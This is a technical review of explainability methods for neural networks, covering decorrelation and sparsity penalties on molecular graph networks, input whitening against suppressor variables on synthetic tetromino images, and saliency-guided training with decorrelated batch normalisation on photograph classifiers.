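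The version in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph networks, differs from the published method in a way that matters to anyone repeating the experiment. The published method takes the absolute value of each weight before comparing them, while the library function compares the signed weights and takes absolute values only for the mean. Changing the weights above to 4, −2, 1 and −1 leaves their sizes the same, but the function returns 0.83 where the published method gives 0.42. The loss multiplier drops from about 80 to 2.5, so passing in the raw weights rewards the network for mixing positive and negative weights as well as for using few of them.

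### What BRO makes orthogonal

BRO's formula compares atoms, although Henderson and colleagues meant the penalty to make channels independent. The code in PyTorch Geometric also compares atoms, using a matrix for each molecule with one row and one column per atom. Users of the library therefore get this version of the penalty, though the published experiments may have used different code.

The confusion matters less for training than it seems to. For a molecule with n atoms and d channels, expanding the squares gives

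$$\lVert H^\top H - I_d\rVert_F^2 = \lVert HH^\top - I_n\rVert_F^2 + (d - n)$$

where the F denotes the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The left side compares channels and the right side compares atoms, and they differ only by a constant. Any change in the network that reduces one reduces the other by the same amount. So BRO does push the channels towards orthonormality, as far as the molecule allows.

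For a small molecule, a BRO of zero guarantees almost nothing about how much the channels overlap. With 20 atoms and 128 channels, orthonormal atoms make BRO zero, but the left side is still 108. If all 128 channels have the same length, the typical cosine between two of them is then 0.21, compared with 0.22 for vectors pointing in random directions.

BRO also pushes the network towards weaker activations on ring atoms, which are the atoms a benzene map should highlight. Suppose k atoms have identical representations that are orthogonal to all the others. The penalty on them is smallest when each representation has a squared length of 1/k. For the six carbons of a benzene ring, this gives a length of 0.41, compared with 1 for an atom unlike any other in the molecule. Ring atoms in real drug-like molecules rarely have identical representations, and the readout can compensate with larger weights,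 but the penalty does not favour ring atoms over others.

### The benchmark

The 2021 experiments use the benchmark of Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, which takes its classification data from McCloskey and colleagues. In four tasks, a model predicts whether a drug-like molecule contains a given fragment or combination of fragments: benzene; fluoride and carbonyl; an unbranched alkane and carbonyl; or an amine, an ether and benzene. For a rule with two fragments, the data contain 1,200 molecules with both, 1,200 with neither and 1,200 with each one alone. This stops one fragment from serving as a shortcut for the other, though other shortcuts can remain.

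A fifth task, CrippenLogP, is a regression. The Crippen model estimates how a compound divides between water and the alcohol octanol by adding up a weight for each atom, fixed by the atom's type. The correct map therefore covers the whole molecule, with a different value for each type of atom. The score is Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

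Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues trained 195 configurations for each combination of task, architecture and attribution method, and scored the maps from the most accurate 10%. CAM and integrated gradients did best overall. The graph convolutional network (GCN) had the highest attribution accuracy of the three architectures compared. In a GCN, each atom receives messages based only on its neighbours' representations. Randomly initialised networks gave maps no better than random ones, which indicates that training produces the signal.

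Random maps score an AUROC of 0.61 on Benzene, well above 0.5. Most of the excess probably comes from taking the best result over all valid answers. For a molecule with 26 atoms and two separate rings, this rule alone raises a random map's expected AUROC to about 0.59. Gains on this task should therefore be measured from 0.61.

The benchmark also includes a test that comes closer to measuring faithfulness. The researchers trained networks to detect one fragment, P, while an increasing share of the positive examples also contained a second fragment, Q. As the share grew, the networks became better at detecting "P and Q" and worse at detecting P alone. The maps from CAM and integrated gradients increasingly marked both fragments, as faithful maps should. Running this test on networks trained with BRO or the Gini penalty would show whether their maps still expose a shortcut, which a score against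 the intended fragment can't show.

### The Gini penalty accounts for the gain on Benzene

Henderson and colleagues used three of the tasks and two architectures, with 80 training runs per combination. They set λ to 0.001 for BRO and m to 5 for the Gini penalty. Because they also trained networks with each penalty alone, the two effects can be separated. These are the AUROC scores for last-layer Grad-CAM on Benzene with a GCN:

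| Penalty during training | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.678 | |
| BRO alone | 0.673 | −0.005 |
| Gini alone | 0.718 | +0.040 |
| Both | 0.715 | +0.037 |

Adding the Gini penalty improves the score by 0.040 without BRO and by 0.042 with it. Adding BRO lowers the score slightly, with or without the Gini penalty. The Gini penalty alone therefore scores slightly higher than the combination, which contradicts Henderson and colleagues' claim that both penalties are needed.

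The Gini effect of 0.04 is probably real. With 80 runs on each side, a difference of that size is more than two standard errors unless the standard deviation across runs is above about 0.13, which would be very large for an AUROC. BRO's difference of 0.005 may well be noise, because it would be more than two standard errors only if the standard deviation were below 0.016.

The network with BRO alone also serves as a control for whether any penalty would produce the gain, and it showed no gain.

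BRO may have been too weak to have an effect. A network can shrink its representation towards zero and keep the same predictions by enlarging its readout weights to match. This doesn't change the Gini penalty, which ignores the overall size of the weights. For a molecule of 20 atoms, the BRO penalty then approaches $\tfrac{0.001}{2}\sqrt{20} \approx 0.002$. A classifier that guesses has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, so making the atom representations orthogonal would reduce the total loss very little. A stronger penalty might have had a clearer effect, good or bad.

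The Gini penalty improves Grad-CAM only slightly, from 0.07 to 0.11 above the random score of 0.61. CAM scores 0.989 on the same task and architecture without any penalty. Switching from Grad-CAM to CAM improves the score by 0.311, nearly eight times as much as the penalty does, and requires no retraining. CAM is usually an option where the Gini penalty is, because the penalty acts on a linear readout after pooling, which is the structure CAM needs.

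### Why CAM and Grad-CAM disagree

This gap is strange because the two methods should agree on a network with CAM's structure. Even a sigmoid after the readout would only multiply every gradient in the molecule by the same positive number, leaving the ranking of the atoms unchanged.

The most likely explanation is that the two methods use different layers. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues apply CAM at the pooling layer and Grad-CAM at a message-passing layer, which updates each atom's representation with information from its neighbours. Any processing between those layers can make the maps differ.

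For example, suppose each atom has a single number h at the message-passing layer, and the network converts it to tanh(3h) before pooling. Let a ring atom have h = 2 and another atom h = 0.3, with a readout weight of 1. CAM gives them 1.00 and 0.72, so the ring atom ranks first. Activation times gradient gives them 0.0001 and 0.44, which reverses the order. The tanh function levels off at 1 for large inputs, so the curve is almost flat at the ring atom and the gradient is close to zero. This version of Grad-CAM therefore treats the ring as unimportant, even though the network detects it strongly.

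Layer normalisation, which rescales each atom's list of numbers to a fixed mean and spread, would be an even more extreme case. It removes the effect of multiplying an atom's list by a constant, so the products of activation and gradient add up to zero at every atom. A map made from these sums would contain no information about the ring, even if the network detects it perfectly. The published formulas are compatible with either explanation, and with others.

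Standard Grad-CAM, which uses each channel's average gradient, might have done better. In the tanh example, it gives both atoms the average gradient of 0.73, so the ring atom scores 1.46 and the other 0.22, which restores the correct order. Averaging would not fix the method in every network, but the 0.678 is a result for the benchmark's variant, not for Grad-CAM in general.

A CAM score of 0.989 means that, by the pooling layer, the unpenalised network's contributions to the prediction already sit almost entirely on the ring, so a penalty had few contributions from other atoms to remove. The map that improved in the Gini result had been poor for some other reason, probably the way the explanation method handles the last steps of the network. Henderson and colleagues had expected CAM and its relatives to benefit most, but on this task CAM had almost no room to improve.

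### Where the penalties made no difference

Henderson and colleagues found that the penalties brought no improvement for TopRep, which reduces CAM to the channel with the largest readout weight. TopRep should have benefited most, because its map depends on the choice of channels. If the readout still uses a dozen channels, as in the workshop paper, the one with the largest weight may represent only part of the evidence.

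Noise may be another reason. Suppose ten channels all respond to the ring, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Their average responds as strongly to the ring, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32. A map that uses a single channel loses this benefit. Sparsity helps when the extra channels contain nothing relevant, but it can make a map worse when they are noisy copies of the right feature. In the original argument for the penalties, repetition among channels is only clutter.

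The penalties also failed to improve the maps on CrippenLogP. This task has no small set of correct atoms, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the failure, because a sparse readout doesn't require a sparse map. The readout could rely on a single channel that holds every atom's Crippen weight, or on two channels if the layer can't output negative numbers. The penalties could in principle have pushed the network towards this solution, but apparently they didn't.

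The null result is weak evidence against the penalties because the task may be a poor test. A referee of Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues asked why Kendall's tau was low for every attribution method and architecture. The dataset is also small, with 1,127 molecules, 20% of them for testing. And a network can predict the Crippen value accurately without using the Crippen weights, in which case a faithful map would score badly. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely given the networks' accuracy.

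### What the chemists preferred

The correct atoms are known only for artificial rules. For the properties that matter in drug design, Henderson and colleagues asked medicinal chemists to judge the explanation maps.

*Gini in a Bottleneck* reports a survey in which chemists at Bayer looked at a few molecules during a presentation. Each question offered the model's map alongside random but plausible alternatives, and the researchers counted how often the model's map was the most popular choice or among the top two. For one solubility question it was the most popular, though the answers varied widely. None of the alternatives came from a network without the penalty, so the survey could show that the maps were better than random ones but not that the penalty had improved them.

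In the 2021 survey, fifteen chemists answered 24 questions, and Henderson and colleagues report that the chemists significantly preferred the explanations from penalised networks. This is the only evidence from the people who would use such explanations, on the kind of molecules they work with.

How much a significant p-value means here depends on how one counts the answers. If every chemist answered every question, there were 360 answers, but they aren't independent, because chemists share the same training and will often agree about a molecule. Suppose each question offers a choice between two maps. If all 360 answers were independent, about 56% in favour of the penalised networks would be significant at the usual 5% level. If the chemists always agreed with one another, there would in effect be 24 answers, and 18 of them (75%) would have to favour the penalised networks. The true threshold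 lies between 56% and 75%.

The survey also lacked the controls needed to show what the chemists were responding to. Maps from networks trained with only BRO or only the Gini penalty would show which penalty mattered, and the Benzene results are a reason not to assume that both did. Another useful control would be a map from the unpenalised network with its lower scores removed, so that it marks as few atoms as the penalised network's map. If chemists liked that map equally well, their preference would be for maps with fewer marked atoms, which can be produced without retraining.

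Even in a well-controlled comparison, a chemist's preference for a map wouldn't show that the map is faithful to the network. Chemists know which groups usually make a molecule less soluble and will favour a map that marks them, but they don't know what the network computed. If the network relies on the molecule's size, a map that marks a greasy side chain will look right to a chemist but misrepresent the network. To test faithfulness, one would replace the side chain with another of the same size and check whether the predicted solubility changes as the map implies.

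### The cost, and later molecular work

On the real assays (laboratory measurements of properties such as solubility), the penalties reduced accuracy. Henderson and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in the measurements that a model's predictions account for. It fell from 0.85 to 0.81 on one assay and from 0.47 to 0.34 on another. Although the second drop in R² is larger, the typical prediction error grew by about 12% in both cases, because it depends on the square root of the unexplained variation. The first model is still good, but the second, which was already weaker before the penalties, now misses two thirds of the variation, so even a perfectly faithful map of it would be a poor guide to the chemistry.

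So the maps chemists prefer can come from less accurate networks. This may be acceptable if a company keeps the original network for predictions and uses the penalised one for ideas, but then the map doesn't explain the predictions the company relies on.

The fourfold increase in training time with BRO is probably easier to fix. For 20 atoms and 128 channels, the product $HH^\top$ takes about 51,000 multiplications, while a single 128-by-128 layer applied to the same atoms takes about 328,000, so the arithmetic alone can't explain the slowdown. It more likely comes from splitting each batch into separate molecules or from computing the norm, and a better implementation could reduce that extra work. But the Benzene results give little reason to use BRO at all.

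Later molecular studies have cited these penalties and pursued related ideas, but none appears to have tested BRO or the Gini penalty independently. The most similar method is concept whitening, which decorrelates the channels and then rotates them so that individual channels line up with concepts people have chosen, such as a chemical property. *Explainable AI in drug discovery* (Proietti, Ragno and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to graph networks for molecular property prediction. The rotation requires examples of each concept, so the channels get their meaning from human labels, which neither BRO nor the Gini penalty uses. Good results with concept whitening would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of decorrelation alone.

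An independent test of the original penalties would need little compute or new code by current standards, because the benchmark's molecules are small and PyTorch Geometric already contains both penalties. The most informative version would test combinations of the two penalties at several strengths, score CAM and standard Grad-CAM at the same layer, and then edit the highlighted atoms to see whether the predictions change.

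## Tests on synthetic images with decorrelated inputs

Henderson and colleagues' penalties act on a network's inner layers. The data can also be decorrelated before training, which leaves no penalty strength to tune. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, using small synthetic images with known evidence. Some of their whitening transforms moved attribution maps much closer to that evidence. But a two-input calculation shows that the best linear model relies on uninformative inputs as much after whitening as before.

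### How an uninformative input earns a weight

The researchers wanted to stop attribution methods from crediting suppressor variables, which a model uses only to cancel noise in other inputs. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two inputs:

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The label z is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The noise terms are Gaussian with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation c. A classifier given only $x_2$ can do no better than chance.

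The best linear classifier multiplies the inverse of the noise covariance matrix by the difference between the class means, which lies entirely along $x_1$:

$$w \propto \begin{pmatrix} s_1^2 & c s_1 s_2\\ c s_1 s_2 & s_2^2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -c\,s_1/s_2\end{pmatrix}$$

With c = 0.8 and equal noise, the weights are (1, −0.8), so the classifier computes $x_1 - 0.8x_2$, where $0.8x_2$ is the best linear estimate of the noise in $x_1$. If both standard deviations are 1, the subtraction cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36 and raises accuracy from 84% to 95%. If $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the weight on $x_2$ grows to −2.4, more than twice the size of the weight on $x_1$, the only informative input.

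The gradient equals these weights, and integrated gradients multiply them by each input's distance from the baseline. Wilming and colleagues show that LIME and SHAP also assign importance to $x_2$. LIME fits a simple linear model around one data point, and SHAP averages an input's contribution over combinations of the other inputs. The methods that give $x_2$ exactly zero all use the correlations in the data. The simplest of these, the pattern method, multiplies the weights by the data's covariance matrix, which gives (1.36, 0) in this example.

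Whether the credit is a mistake depends on what the map is for. Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so any nonzero score for $x_2$ is a false positive. But a faithful map has to credit $x_2$. A doctor looking for signs of a disease would want the zero, while an engineer asking what happens if the second sensor breaks would want the −0.8. Pixel flipping, a relative of the deletion curve, gives better scores to maps that credit $x_2$, which Wilming and colleagues count against it as a measure of correctness.

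Their definition also has a gap. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that two features can each have no association with the label and still matter in combination. The standard example is exclusive-or, which one of the image tasks below uses.

### The images and the scores

The images come from a benchmark that Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built from tetrominoes, shapes made of four blocks. The whitening study uses the version with 8×8 pixels and 10,000 images per dataset. A network has to solve one of four tasks:

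- **Linear.** One class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right, added to a noisy background.
- **Multiplicative.** The shapes have the same positions, but they shrink the background values towards zero instead of adding to them.
- **Rigid.** A T or an L appears at a random position and rotation.
- **XOR.** Both shapes appear in every image, each either added or subtracted. The label depends on whether their signs match.

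In the rigid task, the known evidence is the shape's four pixels. In the other tasks it is the eight pixels of both positions, since an absent T is as informative as a present L. In the XOR task, no single pixel is associated with the label, because each shape is positive in half the images of either class. The evidence in the XOR task follows from how the images are built, not from Wilming and colleagues' definition.

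The background is either white noise, with independent pixels, or the same noise smoothed by a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of three pixels. After smoothing, a pixel next to the shape reveals much of the noise under the shape, which makes that pixel a suppressor. On the linear task in the benchmark's 64×64 version, a linear model reached 90% accuracy on white noise with a signal weight of 0.03. It reached 100% on correlated noise with a weaker signal of 0.02, which suggests how useful suppressor pixels can be.

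Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and applied 16 attribution methods. They required every model to reach 80% test accuracy, which excludes attribution maps from models that never learned the task. But this threshold can't show whether whitening reduces accuracy, since a model that dropped from 99% to 81% would still meet it.

They scored the maps in two ways. Precision takes as many top-ranked pixels as there are evidence pixels and reports the share that are correct. A random map would average 12.5% with eight evidence pixels and about 6% with four. The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least work needed to move the map's scores onto the evidence, treating both as piles of earth of equal mass. The reported score is

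$$1 - \frac{\text{average distance moved}}{\text{largest distance in the image}}$$

so 1 is perfect. This score is lenient. The largest distance in an 8×8 image is 9.9 pixels, so a map that draws a T two rows too low scores 0.80, even though its precision is zero.

Both scores measure localisation, and a map can do well on them without reflecting the model. In the 64×64 experiments, Clark, Wilming and Haufe found that a Laplace filter, an edge detector that does not use the network, beat nearly all the attribution methods on the rigid and XOR tasks with correlated backgrounds.

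### Three transforms nearly close the gap

Whitening has no unique solution. Any matrix W with $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels, whitens them. The study compares four such transforms and a related technique:

- **Sphering** uses $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, which rescales the data along its principal directions and then rotates it back, so that each new feature still corresponds to one pixel.
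- **Symmetric orthogonalisation** does the same with the matrix of average products of pixel values, without subtracting means.
- **Optimal signal preservation** uses the correlation matrix, so differences in variance between pixels don't affect the mixing.
- **Cholesky whitening** goes through the pixels in order, removing from each one what the earlier pixels predict. The top-left pixel keeps its content.
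- **Partial regression** replaces each pixel with what remains after predicting it from all the others. The results can still correlate with one another.

Averaged over all tasks and attribution methods, both scores fell when the background was correlated. Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation brought them nearly back to their level with white-noise backgrounds. Cholesky whitening and partial regression sometimes helped but did not restore the scores as fully, and their maps still showed notable activity outside the shapes.

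The three successful methods are nearly equivalent. Clark and colleagues centre the data first, and on centred data symmetric orthogonalisation is the same as sphering by definition. Their implementation of symmetric orthogonalisation also rescales each pixel, and its results were almost identical to those of optimal signal preservation.

Results also varied a lot around the averages. The supplement compares all 16 methods with and without symmetric orthogonalisation, and Clark and colleagues describe the rise in EMD as slight, with the methods keeping the same general pattern. A slight rise could still nearly close the gap if correlated noise had lowered EMD only a little on average. Maps from integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, went visibly from scattered to concentrated, but the improvement varied across methods and architectures. The researchers don't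 list the combinations that gained nothing, so the average is a poor guide for someone who has already chosen a network and a method.

### Whitening moves the credit, not the reliance

Clark and colleagues also apply the transforms to the two-input model and derive the best linear classifier for the new features. With c = 0.8 and both noise terms at standard deviation 1, their setup gives these weights:

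| Transform | Weight on the second feature, relative to the first |
|---|---|
| None | −0.80 |
| Cholesky, $x_1$ first | −0.69 |
| Sphering | −0.37 |
| Optimal signal preservation | −0.31 |
| Partial regression | 0 |

They conclude that whitening does not fundamentally protect against crediting suppressors. Only partial regression removes the credit here, and they expect even that to fail with more inputs.

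The zero doesn't mean that the classifier has stopped using $x_2$. Partial regression turns the first feature into a multiple of $x_1 - 0.8x_2$, so the subtraction now happens before the classifier instead of inside it. Changing $x_2$ in the original data changes the prediction exactly as before. The same is true of every transform in the table. If δ is the difference between the class means, the best weights for the features Wx are $W^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and the score is

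$$(W^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta)^\top W x = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$$

W cancels out, as the invertible mixing of channels did in CAM. But here the map changes, because it shows each mixed feature separately instead of summing over them. Tracing the gradient back through W to the original inputs would recover (1, −0.8).

Sphering also changes which features carry information. The second feature becomes $-0.30x_1 + 1.18x_2$, which on its own predicts the label with 62% accuracy. It is now important by Wilming and colleagues' definition, so a score for it is no longer a false positive. But on the images, the benchmark still counts only the shape's original pixels as evidence. Clark and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that whitening has to mix informative and uninformative components when a dataset has more underlying signals than features.

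Their supplement gives a nonzero weight on $x_2$ for Cholesky whitening with $x_2$ first, but the best weight is zero. In that order, whitening does not mix $x_2$ with the other feature, so $x_2$ still carries no information about the label, and it is uncorrelated with the other whitened feature. Whether a suppressor gets credit can therefore depend on the order of the pixels, and the image experiments used only one order, row by row from the top left.

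Partial regression also gives zero weight to inputs whose class means agree, however many inputs there are, as long as the classifier is linear, the classes share a covariance matrix and Σ is invertible. The residuals are then $D\Sigma^{-1}x$ for a diagonal matrix D, and the best weights on them are $D^{-1}\delta$, which is zero for those inputs. Its weak results on the images may instead come from the nonlinearity of three of the four tasks, and from heavy smoothing, which makes each pixel almost perfectly predictable from the rest and so leaves tiny residuals and a barely invertible Σ.

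Part of the gain from whitening may come from changes in how visible the tetromino is, rather than from less suppression. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that attributions depended far more on low-level properties of the test images than on suppressors. Whitening amplifies fine detail, which makes the tetromino's sharp edges stand out from the smoothed noise behind it. An attribution method that favours conspicuous pixels would then score better even if the model were using the same information. If whitening raised the Laplace filter's score as much as an attribution method's, that would suggest that the change in the images caused the gain.

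People who only want to remove suppressors from an attribution map can correct the map after training. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend the pattern method to nonlinear networks in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear approximation around one input, then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output across similar training examples. It consistently outperformed other attribution methods on XAI-TRIS, with no change to the network. But a corrected map leaves out inputs the network relies on, so its better score does not mean it is more faithful.

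### Whitening combined with a training penalty

*Improving Clinical Interpretability of Linear Neuroimaging Models Through Feature Whitening* (Petiton, Grigis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the penalties used on neural networks, because it whitens the inputs and also penalises the weights. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 280 volumes of brain tissue and fluid to distinguish people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia from healthy controls. They partially whitened each left-right pair of regions, fully whitened each region's grey matter against its fluid, and converted the trained weights back to the original volumes.

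Without a penalty, translating back would undo the whitening and return the ordinary weights. The L2 penalty on squared weights is what makes a difference. For a fully whitened pair with correlation ρ, penalising the new weights amounts to penalising

$$\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 + 2\rho\,\theta_1\theta_2$$

in terms of the original weights θ. With ρ = 0.8, the cost of equal weights (1, 1) rises from 2 to 3.6, while the cost of (1, −0.8) falls from 1.64 to 0.36. Whitening thus discourages the model from sharing credit between two similar regions, but it makes it cheaper to use one region as a suppressor for the other.

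The published weights fit the first half of this. In the ordinary schizophrenia model, the seven largest weights include the left and right pallidum and the left and right putamen, which are structures deep in the brain. After whitening, only the right one of each remains in that group. Accuracy hardly changed. The AUC went from 76.4% to 76.2% for bipolar disorder and from 81.7% to 81.0% for schizophrenia, and neither difference was significant.

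Nobody knows the correct regions, so Petiton and colleagues compared the weights with meta-analyses of earlier brain studies. Agreement improved significantly for cortical regions in bipolar disorder. In schizophrenia, some key regions moved up the ranking, but the overall correlations were still not significant. The researchers attribute this to differences between brain atlases. Agreement with the literature, like the chemists' preferences, can't show that a map is faithful, particularly when the penalty has also changed the model.

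### From pixels to channels

Clark and colleagues' results don't carry over directly to penalties on inner layers. Whitening an image removes the correlations between positions that turn background pixels into suppressors. DeCov, like the whitening layers that some researchers build into photograph classifiers, decorrelates channels instead, so neighbouring positions within each channel can still be strongly correlated. BRO compares positions, but only within a single molecule, so it can't identify which atoms share noise across a dataset. A penalty also only encourages decorrelation, and the task loss can counteract it.

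The arithmetic of suppression still applies. Suppose one channel contains an object's brightness plus the lighting, and another contains only the lighting, measured from the background. The readout then needs a negative weight on the lighting channel, and a CAM map marks the background. Under a decorrelation penalty, the network could subtract the lighting in an earlier layer and pass on one clean channel for the object. The CAM map would then mark only the object, although changing the background would still change the prediction. Input gradients could still reveal this dependence because they trace the prediction back to the pixels. If a penalty improves the CAM map but leaves the input gradients on the background, the network has probably moved its use of the background to an earlier layer.

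## Photograph classifiers trained with decorrelation or class-specific filters

Nobody constructs a photograph's label from chosen pixels, so researchers have to judge attribution maps by deletion curves or by outlines drawn by annotators. SaliencyDecor, by Karkehabadi and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to improve such maps through decorrelation. It adds whitening to saliency-guided training, an older method that involves no decorrelation. In the one deletion test that compares the two, saliency-guided training alone achieves more than half of the total improvement.

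### Training a network to ignore low-gradient pixels

Saliency-guided training comes from Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*. They reasoned that if gradient maps are faithful, pixels that don't matter should have gradients near zero. At each training step, the procedure computes the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel of an image X and replaces the k lowest-ranked pixels with random values. The network then classifies both the original image and the masked image X̃, and training minimises

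$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two predicted distributions over classes differ. The network lowers it by becoming insensitive to the pixels that already had small gradients. The term therefore acts as a sparsity penalty, concentrating the gradient on fewer pixels, but it works through the predictions rather than an L1 norm.

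On CIFAR-10, the procedure takes 3.3 times as long as ordinary training. Ismail and colleagues report 124 epochs (passes over the training data) of 75 seconds each, compared with 118 epochs of 24 seconds for ordinary training. The procedure also doubles the memory needed.

They tested the maps on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, by painting the highest-ranked pixels black and tracking the network's accuracy. For every gradient-based method they tried, accuracy fell faster after saliency-guided training. They didn't run this test on their photograph datasets because MNIST was the only dataset where they knew what an uninformative pixel looks like. To show why this matters, they repeated the test on a standard MNIST network, first replacing pixels with the mean value instead of black, then also retraining the network afterwards, and neither accuracy curve resembled the one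 from black pixels.

Even on MNIST, a steeper curve doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful map. The gradient at a blank pixel describes how the output would change if ink appeared there. A network may tell a 7 from a 9 partly by the gap that a 9 would fill, and a faithful gradient map then marks that gap. But the gap is already black, so deleting it changes nothing and the curve stays flat. Saliency-guided training puts random values into blank areas and penalises changes in the network's output. This should shrink the gradients there, move the pen strokes up the ranking, and make accuracy fall sooner. The standard network's map could therefore score worse even if it is just as faithful.

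### Whitening a layer during training

SaliencyDecor does its whitening with decorrelated batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation rescales each channel to zero mean and unit variance over the current batch of images. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) also makes the channels uncorrelated. Huang and colleagues first tried PCA whitening, which rotates the data onto its principal directions and orders them by variance. This failed because the order can change between batches. If two directions have variances of 1.1 and 1.0 in one batch and 1.0 and 1.1 in the next, they swap places, and the next layer receives each feature through the other's channel. With this problem, which Huang and colleagues call stochastic axis swapping, a four-layer network on MNIST did little better than guessing.

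Karkehabadi and colleagues list axis swapping among the harms of correlated features, but Huang and colleagues attribute it to PCA whitening. ZCA whitening, also called sphering, solves the problem by rotating the data back afterwards.

Both methods divide the channels into groups and whiten each group separately. This saves computation and is often unavoidable. Suppose a layer has 512 channels and produces one vector per image, and a batch has 128 images. After subtracting the mean, the vectors span at most 127 directions, so at least 385 directions have no variance to rescale. Groups of 64, the size SaliencyDecor uses, avoid this problem, but their variance estimates are still noisy. Even if the 64 channels were uncorrelated with unit variance, the variances estimated from 128 vectors would range from about 0.09 to 2.9 along the principal directions, and whitening would correct for differences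 that don't exist. The problem is smaller in convolutional layers because every position of the image counts as a sample. *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening* (2020) identifies the randomness of batch statistics as the key to why some whitening methods train better than others.

### What the decorrelation penalty has left to do

SaliencyDecor whitens a layer's output, passes it to the classifier, and trains with three terms:

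$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert \tilde Z^\top \tilde Z - I\rVert_F$$

The second term is the masking term from saliency-guided training, which masks the lowest 25% of pixels and uses α = 0.1. The third is the decorrelation penalty, with λ = 0.01. Each column of $\tilde Z$ holds the whitened channel values of one sample.

The penalty compares samples, but the argument about diffuse gradients is about channels. This mismatch makes little difference to training, as with BRO's atoms and channels. What remains to be penalised after whitening matters more.

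Within a group, the channels are already uncorrelated and have unit variance, whatever the network's weights are, so the penalty can't change the entries of $\tilde Z\tilde Z^\top$ for those channels. If there were only one group, the penalty would be a constant with no effect on training. With 512 channels in eight groups, 12% of channel pairs lie within a group, and the penalty can act only on the other 88%. Using the penalty just for correlations between groups could be sensible, but the accuracy results suggest that it matters little. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 changed accuracy only from 95.17% to 95.02%.

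The version for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, whitens a copy of the final image vector and uses it only to compute the penalty. The classifier uses the original vector. Whitening removes correlations within a group from the copy before the penalty is computed, so the penalty does not push training to remove them from the original.

The masking step also has two descriptions. One formula ranks pixels by the absolute input gradient, $|\nabla_X f|$. The published algorithm instead takes absolute gradients at the whitened layer and projects them back to the input, but it does not define the projection. The two can rank pixels differently because the second takes absolute values before summing over channels.

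### One deletion test, on handwritten digits

Karkehabadi and colleagues report the area under the deletion curve on MNIST, where smaller is better:

| Training | Area |
|---|---|
| Standard | 5353 |
| Saliency-guided | 4459 |
| SaliencyDecor | 3707 |

If both axes run from 0 to 100%, these areas correspond to average accuracies of about 54%, 45% and 37% during the deletion. Saliency-guided training accounts for 894 of the total reduction of 1,646, or 54%.

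The other 46% may not come from decorrelation, because the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Ismail and colleagues recommend masking a large share of pixels on MNIST, because most are uninformative, and found that a weight of 1 on the masking term worked well in all their experiments. SaliencyDecor masks 25% with a weight of 0.1. If the saliency-guided baseline used the original settings, the two networks differ in their masking as well as their whitening. If it used SaliencyDecor's settings, it was a weakened version of the older method. Whitening also equalises the variances of the channels, and separating that effect from decorrelation would require a network with equalised variances but correlated channels.

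The obvious missing experiment is a deletion curve for a network trained with whitening but no masking. Karkehabadi and colleagues' transformer is close to this, since they describe its training objective as the task loss plus the decorrelation loss, with no masking term, but they report only its accuracy.

The SaliencyDecor paper shows example maps for the photograph datasets, which look sharper and more focused on the object. It gives no deletion curve, pointing game or other score for these maps, so the evidence that the method improves attribution on photographs consists of selected pictures.

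### Accuracy rises, but the ablation is hard to believe

The accuracy results cover more ground (figures in %):

| Dataset and network | Standard | Saliency-guided | SaliencyDecor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 73.5 | 73.0 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6 | 92.9 | 95.1 |
| Caltech-101 (objects), ResNet-18 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
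| Birds, convolutional network | 93.6 | 94.3 | 95.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, small transformer | 72.4 | 72.9 | 73.1 |

SaliencyDecor matches or beats the accuracy of standard training in every case. Most of the gains are small, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 the difference is about 50 of 10,000 test images. But the results show no sign of the accuracy loss that the Gini penalty and BRO caused on real chemical assays.

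In an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see which matter, ResNet-18 reached 94.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training, 92.77% with saliency-guided training, 81.40% with decorrelated batch normalisation (whitening) alone, and 95.12% with the full method. Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that whitening is not enough by itself and that the benefit comes from combining it with masking.

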